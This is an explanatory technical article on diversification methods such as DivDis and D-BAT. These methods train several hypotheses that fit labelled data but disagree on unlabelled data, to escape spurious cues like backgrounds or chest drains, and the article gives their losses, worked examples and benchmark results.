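# Training several diverse hypotheses to avoid spurious cues, and when this fails

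## Why one dataset can support several rules

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples. Given pictures labelled "cow" or "camel", a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the labels, and developers then use the model on new pictures. Often more than one rule reproduces the labels. The training data then give no reason to prefer one rule over another, even though the rules may give opposite answers on new kinds of pictures. Diversification methods train several models that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data. The aim is for at least one model to follow the rule the developers intended.

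*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses cows and camels as its running example. Every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model that sorts the pictures by animal gets all of them right, and so does a model that sorts them by background. A labelled picture of a cow on sand would show which rule is correct, but the training set contains none.

A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to every input, implemented as one trained model or as one of several output heads on a shared network. In the example, the animal is the intended feature, which defines the true label and stays predictive when the data change. The background is a spurious cue, which predicts the label in the training data but not after the change. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training data, such as a collection of pictures in which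 cows also stand on sand. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which fits a single model by minimising its average error on the labelled data. Both the animal rule and the background rule bring that error to zero, so the ERM objective scores them equally.

### Complete and incomplete correlations

Real data are rarely as tidy as the cows and camels example. A well-known medical case involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a drain into the chest. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which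 is the chance that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC did not reveal that the model performed worse on the patients who most need a diagnosis, since patients with a drain are already being treated.

In that test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the correlation is incomplete. In a complete spurious correlation, the cue predicts every training label correctly, as grass and sand do. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a training set built so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases contain a drain. A rule based only on drains misses a quarter of the positive cases there, so ERM can reduce training error by also using features of the lung. Under a complete correlation, lung features can't reduce training error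 because the cue alone already brings it to zero.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of such failures, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test data into groups $g$, one for each combination of label and cue, and take the accuracy of hypothesis $h$ on whichever group it handles worst:

$$\text{WGA}(h) = \min_{g} \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbf{1}[h(x) = y]$$

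Here $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$. Suppose 95% of the animals in a test set stand on their usual background. A model that relies only on the background has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

### Underspecification and the limits of held-out data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Lee and colleagues express the same idea as a set. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the hypotheses a model can represent and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of hypothesis $f$ on the source distribution $p$. The near-optimal set is

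$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. With cows and camels, both the animal rule and the background rule belong to it even at $\varepsilon = 0$.

Developers normally test a model on examples held out of training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training set, but it cannot separate the members of the near-optimal set. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, each hypothesis in that set is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the source distribution. Two hypotheses can disagree on an example only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so they disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a thousand held-out pictures will on average contain at most twenty on which the two differ. Collecting more pictures from the same source does not raise that share.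 The bound also does not limit how much the hypotheses disagree outside the source distribution. For example, the animal rule and the background rule, which agree on every training picture, disagree on every cow in the desert.

An experiment with image compression shows how misleading same-source testing can be. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each class in the ImageNet photo collection one of 22 JPEG compression settings and recompressed the training images, varying how often an image received its class's setting. People can hardly see the traces of compression, but the networks used them. As the correlation between class and setting grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed like the training images, but strong correlations lowered accuracy on the original test images. A developer who had only the recompressed test images would have concluded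 that the model was improving.

Models with equal test scores can also differ in ways that nobody planned. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same data with the same code, changing only details such as the random seed. The models performed equally well on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. They found this pattern in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

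However, underspecification does not explain every reliance on a spurious cue. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with cases in which the cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, no model that ignores the ink can match the accuracy of one that uses it. The intended rule is then outside the near-optimal set, so searching that set will not find it. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) therefore assume in *Agree to Disagree* that at least one hypothesis is optimal on both the training data and the OOD data.

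### Simplicity bias

ERM returns one member of the near-optimal set, and the learning algorithm (the architecture, pretraining and optimiser together) influences which one. The algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to select some rules over others that also fit the data. Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple rules, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one class has positive values and the other negative values, and four if the classes alternate in five strips. They built datasets with one feature of the first kind and many of the second, each sufficient to predict every label. To find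 out which features a trained network used, they shuffled some features' values across examples, which breaks their link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect on performance, even when there were 249 of them.

The same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the complex features once the researchers removed the simple one, so lack of capacity does not explain the result. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels and each complex feature could predict all of them, but the networks still used the simple one and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data.

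It is less certain how far this bias extends to natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. Their own rigorous analysis covers networks with one hidden layer. Linking the bias to spurious cues also depends on the hypothesis, stated explicitly by Shah and colleagues, that spurious cues tend to be the simple ones. The bias helps when the intended feature is simpler than the spurious cue.

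An ensemble, a group of networks trained independently and then combined, may still learn only one rule. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles trained on their datasets relied only on the simplest feature. Lee and colleagues saw a related pattern in a small task with three informative inputs, where independently trained models all used roughly the same mix of the three. The members of an ensemble start from different random values but share a learning algorithm, and therefore a bias. This is compatible with the finding that random seeds alter behaviour on stress tests, because seeds probably matter most where the bias is weak and have little effect when one cue is much simpler than the rest.

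### The test datasets

The main experiments on diversification use a small number of image datasets.

- MNIST-CIFAR, which Shah and colleagues introduced, joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the training data a zero always accompanies a car and a one always accompanies a truck. In the diversification experiments the photograph is the intended feature and the digit the spurious cue. Four standard networks in Shah and colleagues' tests used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.
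- Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. Waterbirds-CC is Lee and colleagues' harder version, in which they removed every mismatched picture from the labelled data to make the correlation complete.
- CelebA-CC applies the same treatment to a collection of celebrity faces. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious cue is gender.
- Office-Home contains 65 categories of object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Nobody planted a cue in it. Models train on some styles and face another at test time.
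- Camelyon17 is a tumour-detection dataset with images from several hospitals. The version that Lee and colleagues used has 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a hospital absent from the labelled data.

Some of these datasets are old by the field's standards but remain in use. For example, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) test on Waterbirds and CelebA in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

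### Spurious cues in current models

Much larger models and training sets have not eliminated the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on general image recognition and 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading, the correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The size and quality of the training data predicted robustness more consistently than model size. The largest model tested has 3.6 billion parameters, so the study does not cover the leading commercial systems.

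In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on questions about rendered scenes, such as whether a cube is narrow enough to pass between two other objects. A cube close to the camera can look wider than a distant gap it would easily fit through. Dan balanced the questions so that the objects' flat appearance in the picture suggested the right answer exactly half the time. The models' accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points lower when appearance suggested the wrong answer. Two of the five relations mix this effect with occlusion or borderline cases, and without them the drop was 7 to 29 points. When the models received the objects' coordinates and the definition of each relation, they answered 99 to 100% of questions correctly, so they could reason about the layout once they had it. These figures come from runs at low reasoning effort. More reasoning reduced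 the drop on the "fits through" questions for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 but did not eliminate it.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 real questions with a misleading cue, and all 15 models it tested scored below random guessing. This result needs more caution because the paper selected its questions from GPT-4o's errors, which lowers scores by design, and newer models have since replaced those it tested.

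The chest drain has also persisted as a cue. All six models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), which learned from images paired with text, did better on X-rays with drains than on those without, according to Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. When they tested one of the six, MedCLIP, they found a much smaller difference, with an AUC of 0.840 against 0.812. They also found drains in three of the five images labelled "no drain" that they inspected, so the true size of the gap is hard to know.

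### The argument for diversification

If ERM tends to return the simplest rule and independent retraining tends to return it again, a natural response is to search for alternatives during training. Diversification methods train K hypotheses on the same labelled data with an added diversity loss, which penalises the hypotheses for being alike on unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the motivation as covering the near-optimal set better, so that one of the hypotheses found also works on OOD data. Four premises are needed to conclude that a user will end up with a model that relies on the intended feature.

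1. The unlabelled data separate the rules. They include inputs, such as cows on sand, to which the spurious rule and the intended rule assign different labels.
2. The diversity loss captures a difference in features. When it counts two hypotheses as different, they really do rely on different properties of the input.
3. Training finds the intended rule among the K hypotheses, and not just further rules that fit the labelled data equally well.
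4. Someone can pick that hypothesis out. This step, called disambiguation, needs extra information, such as a few labels for the new data. Benoit and colleagues set it aside in their experiments by assuming a perfect chooser that always selects the best of the K.

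## What it means for two hypotheses to differ

We cannot directly read which features a trained network uses, so a diversity loss has to rely on a proxy that can be computed for any pair of hypotheses and that tends to change when their features do.

Comparing two networks' weights is a poor way to tell whether their hypotheses differ, because networks with different weights can still compute the same function from the same spurious cue. For example, reordering a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes none of its predictions. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that compared weights.

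Later methods compare behaviour instead, in one of three ways. Gradient-based methods compare how each hypothesis responds to small changes in an input. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, from Pagliardini and colleagues) checks whether two hypotheses give the same label to each unlabelled input. DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate, from Lee and colleagues) checks whether one hypothesis's predictions carry information about another's across a whole set of unlabelled inputs.

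### The common objective

Benoit and colleagues write D-BAT and DivDis in a single notation, which also fits the gradient-based methods. For K hypotheses, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j \neq i} A(h_i, h_j)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ is the loss of hypothesis $h_i$ on the labelled data, and $A(h_i, h_j)$ is the diversity loss, which is high when two hypotheses are alike. There are $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs, so the second term is the weight α times the average diversity loss of a pair. Setting α to zero gives an ordinary ensemble. If α is very large, a hypothesis can lower the total loss by getting training examples wrong, as long as this makes it differ more from the others.

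D-BAT and DivDis calculate $A$ on unlabelled data, where disagreement does not raise the classification loss. The survey *Diversity in Machine Learning* (2018) describes an earlier method, UDEED (Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble), which maximised the accuracy of several models on labelled data and their diversity on unlabelled data.

### Different responses to small changes

Suppose a network outputs a score for "cow". Its input gradient has one number per pixel, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes. The large numbers fall on the animal's pixels if the network relies on the animal, and on background pixels if it relies on the background.

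*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) turned this contrast into a diversity loss. For each pair of models, the loss takes the dot product of their gradients, which is near zero when the models respond to different pixels. If a pretrained network first converts the picture into features, the gradients are taken with respect to those features instead of pixels. The loss uses the labelled training inputs, because two models can give the same correct answer there and still react differently to a change in the picture.

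The supplement to the published version, *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2022), explains why the loss compares the networks' gradients with respect to the input rather than their internal activations. Activations in different networks have no common order, so comparing them unit by unit has the same defect as comparing weights. Every network receives the same input, so the gradients are comparable.

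Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, replaced the dot product with the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$A(h_1, h_2) = \cos^2\big(\nabla h_1(x), \nabla h_2(x)\big)$$

The justification starts by adding a little random noise to the input $x$. When the noise is very small, each model's output changes almost linearly, and the correlation between the two outputs equals the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the gradients. The mutual information between the outputs, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\cos^2\theta)$. It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and about 0.14 when they are 60 degrees apart. Because the cosine is squared, gradients that point in opposite directions count as fully alike.

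Perpendicular gradients do not guarantee different predictions, however. Suppose images have only two pixels, and these are always equally bright in natural images. One model outputs the brightness of the left pixel, and the other outputs the brightness of the right. Their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, yet the models agree on every natural image.

Real photographs have the same property on a larger scale, since they fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel grids. Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small images, each of which predicts the label by itself. With the squared-cosine loss alone, individual models relied on one or a few pixels. They had to train far more than 32 models before any used something other than the easiest tile, a handwritten digit.

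Their remedy uses unlabelled data. They first fit a model of what natural inputs look like, either with principal component analysis or with a neural network called a variational autoencoder. This lets them project any gradient onto the directions in which natural inputs vary, a surface known as the data manifold. A second penalty then measures how far each gradient lies from its projection:

$$\left\lVert \text{proj}(\nabla h(x)) - \nabla h(x) \right\rVert^2$$

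In the two-pixel example, natural pictures vary in only one direction, with both pixels brightening together. Both gradients project to (½, ½), and each model incurs a penalty of ½. A model can avoid the penalty only if its gradient points along that direction, and two non-zero gradients along the same line cannot be perpendicular. The number of mutually independent models therefore cannot exceed the number of directions in which natural inputs vary. Teney and colleagues estimated that the collages vary in about 24 directions, and adding models beyond 24 stopped helping.

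Pagliardini and colleagues tried the original dot-product loss with two classifiers on images that stack one digit on another. Some settings lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, while others barely increased the use of the harder digit. They suggest that a network's gradients can be orthogonal in many ways while encoding the same information. The trial was small, and they note that more classifiers might help, since the original work used up to 96.

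### Disagreement on unlabelled data

D-BAT starts from the question of how wrong a single trained model could be on new data. Let $h_1$ be that model and $h_{\text{ood}}$ the unknown true labelling of the OOD data. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h, h')$ be the share of OOD inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ give different labels, so that the error of $h_1$ is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1, h_{\text{ood}})$. Let $\mathcal{H}_t$ be the set of hypotheses that fit the training data as well as possible.

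Let $h^*$ be the hypothesis that Pagliardini and colleagues assume to be optimal on both the training data and the OOD data. If $h^*$ makes no mistakes on the OOD data, disagreeing with it there is the same as being wrong. And because $h^*$ is one member of $\mathcal{H}_t$, the disagreement between $h_1$ and $h^*$ cannot exceed the largest disagreement between $h_1$ and any member:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1, h_{\text{ood}}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}_t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1, h_2)$$

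One can estimate the right-hand side without OOD labels by training a second model to fit the training data while disagreeing with the first as often as possible on unlabelled inputs. A similar quantity, called discrepancy, appears in domain adaptation, the theory of transferring a model from one data distribution to another. Discrepancy is normally a maximum over all hypotheses, and restricting it to those that fit the training data gives a tighter bound.

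The bound limits the error of the first hypothesis but does not show that the second is the intended rule. Suppose $h_1$ labels cows and camels by background, and 30 of 100 unlabelled pictures show an animal on the wrong background. The rule that labels by animal disagrees with $h_1$ on those 30. A flexible network might fit the training set and disagree with $h_1$ on all 100. The bound would still be correct, since it would only limit the error of $h_1$ to 100%, but the network would mislabel the 70 pictures that $h_1$ labels correctly.

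Two changes turn the bound into a training objective. D-BAT minimises a measure of agreement, where the derivation maximises disagreement. It also drops the strict requirement that $h_2$ belong to $\mathcal{H}_t$ and simply adds the ordinary training loss. With two classes, the diversity loss on an unlabelled input is

$$A(h_1, h_2) = -\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first model assigns to class 0, and so on. If each model drew a label at random from its own probabilities, the expression in brackets would be the chance that the two draws differ.

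For example, suppose the first model gives class 0 a probability of 0.9 and the second gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. The bracket is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If both give 0.9 to class 0, the bracket falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.71. At confidences of 0.99, the loss is 0.02 when the models disagree and 3.92 when they agree, and the loss for agreement grows without limit as both confidences approach 1. If the first model gives each class 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 whatever the second model predicts, so that input does not influence the second model.

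With more than two classes, D-BAT groups them into two: the class that one of the two models ranks highest, and everything else. Pagliardini and colleagues report that the method works well whichever model supplies the top class. Suppose a new model trained on Office-Home gives a picture a 0.7 probability of being a mug. If an earlier model gives "mug" 0.8, the loss is 0.97. If the earlier model gives it 0.1 instead, the loss falls to 0.42. Disagreement guides training less when there are more classes, because a model that must disagree with another has 64 other labels available in Office-Home, compared with only one in a two-class problem.

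### Independence of predictions

DivDis rejects the idea that two hypotheses should disagree as often as possible. Lee and colleagues ask for predictions that are close to statistically independent, so that knowing one hypothesis's label for an unlabelled input does not help to guess the other's. The diversity loss is the mutual information between the two predictions:

$$I(h_1, h_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

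Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled inputs to which $h_1$ gives label $a$ and $h_2$ gives label $b$, $p_1(a)$ is the share to which $h_1$ gives label $a$, and $p_2(b)$ is the share to which $h_2$ gives label $b$. If the predictions are independent, $p(a,b)$ equals $p_1(a)\,p_2(b)$ for every pair of labels, so each logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

A balanced predictor gives each of two labels to half the inputs. Its inverse always gives the other label, so the two never agree. The label pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) each occur on half the inputs, compared with a quarter if the predictors were independent, so the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is the maximum for two labels, and two identical balanced predictors also reach it. If the second predictor is instead balanced and independent of the first, the two agree on half the inputs, all four label pairs are equally common,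 and the mutual information is zero.

A predictor that gives the same label to every input also has a mutual information of zero with any other. Its label never changes, so it reveals nothing. Without a further term, a head could follow the training labels on labelled pictures, answer "cow" to every unlabelled one and receive a perfect diversity score. Lee and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each hypothesis:

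$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, \hat{p}\big) = \sum_a p_i(a) \ln \frac{p_i(a)}{\hat{p}(a)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the hypothesis predicts labels in the proportions $\hat{p}$ and grows as its proportions move away from them. If the prior $\hat{p}$ is one half for each of two labels, a hypothesis that always predicts the same label has a penalty of ln 2. The prior is usually the label distribution of the training set, which assumes that the new data have roughly the same mix of labels, although Lee and colleagues found that DivDis is not very sensitive to this choice.

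The table compares the losses for a balanced first predictor and four possible second predictors. The D-BAT figures assume confidences of 0.9, and the other two columns assume fully confident predictions.

| Second predictor | Agreement with the first | D-BAT loss | Mutual information | Label-proportion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 1.71 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Exact inverse | 0% | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
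| Independent and balanced | 50% | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 0.96 | 0 | 0.69 |

In practice DivDis averages predicted probabilities instead of counting hard labels, so less confident predictions give lower mutual information. At confidences of 0.9, a balanced predictor and its inverse have a mutual information of about 0.22. Averaging also means that neither term penalises a head that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on every unlabelled input, because its average prediction is balanced and it has zero mutual information with any other head. Under D-BAT such a head has a loss of 0.69 on every input, compared with 0.20 for heads that disagree at confidences of 0.9.

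The two losses also need different amounts of data at a time. D-BAT's loss can be computed for each input separately and then summed. DivDis uses mutual information, which must be estimated from a set of inputs because an estimate from one input is always zero. Pagliardini and colleagues object that calculating it properly requires all or most of the unlabelled data. DivDis estimates it from each batch, the small random sample that a training step uses. The estimate needs more data as the number of classes grows, since 65 classes give 4,225 label combinations for each pair of heads.

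### Training in sequence or all at once

D-BAT trains separate networks one after another.

1. Train $h_1$ with ERM and then keep it fixed.
2. Create a second network, $h_2$, with random starting weights.
3. At each step, draw labelled and unlabelled examples. Calculate the classification loss of $h_2$ on the labelled ones and its agreement with $h_1$ on the unlabelled ones.
4. Add α times the agreement to the classification loss, and adjust only the weights of $h_2$ to reduce the sum.
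5. For each further hypothesis, repeat the procedure with the agreement averaged over all earlier networks.

DivDis trains one network with several output heads. The heads share every layer except the last.

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and a batch of unlabelled ones, and pass both through the network.
2. Calculate the classification loss of every head on the labelled batch.
3. On the unlabelled batch, calculate the mutual information for every pair of heads and the label-proportion penalty for every head.
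4. Add the three parts, with one weight for the mutual information and another for the penalty, and adjust the shared layers and all the heads together.

A DivDis step takes about twice as long as an ERM step because the network processes two batches. Additional heads add little computation. D-BAT trains a new network for each hypothesis, in a separate run. When Lee and colleagues trained two DivDis heads on a small two-dimensional task, both first learned something close to the ERM solution and diverged only after the classification loss had fallen.

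Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training all the networks simultaneously with their loss. They found the training unstable, and in a two-dimensional example it produced two moderately complex rules instead of the simple one that ERM finds. They advise against simultaneous training because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, so the simplest rule may be the intended one. Sequential training always keeps that rule as $h_1$.

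With a gradient loss, by contrast, sequential training made each model only marginally different from the one before, according to the 2022 supplement to *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. On the collages, every new model used another pixel of the same digit and none moved to another tile. Training all the models in parallel worked much better. The two findings are compatible because they concern different losses. Switching to a neighbouring pixel satisfies a gradient loss but does little to reduce D-BAT's loss if both pixels lead to the same labels.

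The definition of difference also limits how much the hypotheses can share. Teney and colleagues warn against training a shared feature extractor with their gradient loss. The extractor could copy the same information into several channels, and heads that use different channels would then have perpendicular gradients without using different information. Such copies would not make heads differ under DivDis, since heads that use the same information in the same way give the same labels. A fixed extractor avoids the copying, but Pagliardini and colleagues point out that no head can use a feature the extractor has already discarded.

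D-BAT and DivDis differ in both the loss and the order of training, so comparing them directly cannot show which difference matters. Benoit and colleagues therefore built DivDis-Seq, which trains hypotheses one at a time with the DivDis loss. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does the reverse, applying D-BAT's loss to every pair in an ensemble that trains in parallel.

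### Whether different outputs imply different features

Lee and colleagues argue that disagreement alone does not show that two hypotheses rely on different features. For example, one rule might answer "camel" for sand and "cow" for grass, while a second answers the reverse. The two rules disagree on every picture, yet both use only the ground. Their mutual information is as high as that of two identical rules, because each rule's answer determines the other's.

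D-BAT's objective also rewards fitting the labelled data, so it penalises the reversed rule, which calls every training cow a camel. Theorem 3.1 in Pagliardini and colleagues' paper makes this precise for inputs with two binary features, which one can think of as colour $c$ and shape $s$. In the labelled data, colour, shape and label are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 equally often. The first model predicts the label from colour alone. In the proof, half the unlabelled inputs have $c=1, s=0$ and the other half have $c=0, s=1$. Under these assumptions, a second model that minimises D-BAT's objective predicts the label from shape alone.

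| Colour | Shape | Data | Colour rule | Inverse colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | labelled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | labelled | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | unlabelled | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | unlabelled | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The proof consists of filling in the last column. The labelled data determine the first two answers. The other two follow because the agreement loss on each mismatched input is smallest when the second model contradicts the colour rule with full confidence. The inverse colour rule and the shape rule give identical answers on the unlabelled rows, so the diversity loss cannot separate them, but the labelled rows rule out the inverse colour rule because it is wrong on both.

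The same table supports Pagliardini and colleagues' objection to mutual information. On the unlabelled rows the shape rule is the exact opposite of the colour rule, so their mutual information is at its maximum and DivDis would treat the pair as alike. D-BAT has a corresponding weakness when the unlabelled data also contain matched inputs, where colour and shape both give the right answer, because its loss pushes the second model to contradict the colour rule there too. Benoit and colleagues prove for a two-dimensional example that the inverse of the colour rule can then have the lower loss despite its errors on the labelled data, because the penalty for confident agreement has no limit. Which loss works better therefore depends on the mix of unlabelled inputs.

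Theorem 3.1 also depends on there being only two features. With only four possible inputs, the second model must learn the shape rule. Real inputs have many more properties, some of which reveal whether an example is from the labelled or the unlabelled set. In Camelyon17, for example, images from the unlabelled hospital can look different from the rest. A second network could give the same answers as the first on images from the labelled hospitals and the opposite answers on images from the unlabelled one. It would fit every label and disagree on every unlabelled image, but it would still detect tumours with the first network's feature. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that D-BAT fails to promote diverse features when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning such features.

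Statistical independence doesn't guarantee that two hypotheses use different features either. Suppose the labelled objects are red in class 0 and blue in class 1, and the unlabelled objects are red, orange, green and blue in equal numbers. One rule puts red and orange in class 0, and another puts red and green there. Both fit the labels. On the unlabelled objects they agree half the time, their mutual information is zero and their label proportions are balanced. The DivDis loss is therefore as low as it can be, even though both rules use only colour.

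Very small changes to an input can also make two models disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues generated unlabelled points for a two-dimensional example by nudging training points until the two models disagreed. They report that this does not work for deep networks with complex inputs, because those networks are so sensitive that some tiny nudge will nearly always produce disagreement.

Tuning α can limit these shortcuts but does not remove them. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to one millionth, the smallest being for a large network on Camelyon17. They explain that large networks can more easily disagree without using different features, so these networks need a smaller α. They also note that when the unlabelled data resemble the training data and the first model already handles them well, a second model that must disagree strongly may have to give wrong answers.

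## Evidence that the methods can escape a spurious cue

The first evidence for DivDis and D-BAT comes from the two 2022 papers that introduced them. In some of their datasets the researchers added the spurious cue, so a large rise in accuracy shows that a hypothesis no longer depends on it. Other datasets involve real changes, such as a move to a new hospital, where nobody knows exactly which cues mislead a model. Benoit and colleagues later found that accuracy can fall by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data change and by up to 20 when the network changes, so the 2022 experiments show what the methods can do under favourable conditions.

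### A task with two visible rules

Lee and colleagues first tried DivDis on points in a square. The labelled points of class 0 all lie in the upper left quarter and the labelled points of class 1 in the lower right, so "left or right" and "up or down" each predict every label. The unlabelled points fill the whole square, and the true rule is "left or right".

ERM divides the square along a diagonal. This boundary is correct on the two labelled quarters and half of each unlabelled quarter, which is 75% of the square. The "left or right" rule is correct everywhere, while the "up or down" rule is correct on only half the square. Lee and colleagues' two heads learned rules close to these, so one head was much better than ERM and the other was worse.

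In a harder version, the researchers added noise to the horizontal coordinate, so the true rule no longer fitted every labelled point. One head still learned that rule.

### Planted cues that predict every label

To build Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues removed 240 pictures of birds on the wrong background from a training set of 4,795. Their unlabelled data were the original validation pictures, which include such birds. They trained two heads and used 16 labelled pictures from the new data to choose between them. The chosen head reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks and 33.4% for the gradient method from *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. Random guessing would give 50%, but a model that follows the background does worse on mismatched birds.

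The difference is not due to the 16 labels used for selection. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to the ordinary ensemble, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, presumably because neither network had learned a rule worth selecting.

They built further datasets in the same way. Their other versions of CelebA-CC use pairs of facial attributes other than hair colour and gender. MultiNLI-CC is a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its cue is the presence of negation words such as "never". The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss.

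| Dataset | Label | Cue | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
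| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did worse than both baselines on the wavy-hair task. ERM already reached 71.9% there, which suggests that the network was not strongly biased toward the cue. In that case, training the hypotheses to differ may move them away from a rule that was already fairly good.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines were at a disadvantage. They used no unlabelled data from the new distribution and were designed for incomplete correlations. Group DRO gives more weight to rare combinations, such as water birds on land, but the Waterbirds-CC training set contains no such combinations. Pagliardini and colleagues raise the same problem for methods that give extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong, since the model may get none wrong when the correlation is complete.

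JTT (Just Train Twice) is one of these reweighting methods. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on the original Waterbirds and 26.5% on Waterbirds-CC, while DivDis scored 85.6% and 82.4%. Removing 240 pictures lowered JTT's accuracy by about 60 points and DivDis's by about three. Unlabelled pictures and a diversity loss can evidently make up for the missing examples. It is harder to say whether the diversity loss makes better use of the unlabelled pictures than other methods would, because none of these baselines used them.

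The comparison with the gradient method was also uneven. Lee and colleagues used their own implementation and trained only two models with it, far fewer than its inventors had used. The collage task is a fairer test. For each of the four images in a collage, Lee and colleagues reported the best accuracy any model achieved; guessing gives 50%. Four DivDis heads reached 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on photographs. Sixteen separate networks trained with the gradient loss reached 72.1%, 64.6% and 58.4%, without any unlabelled data.

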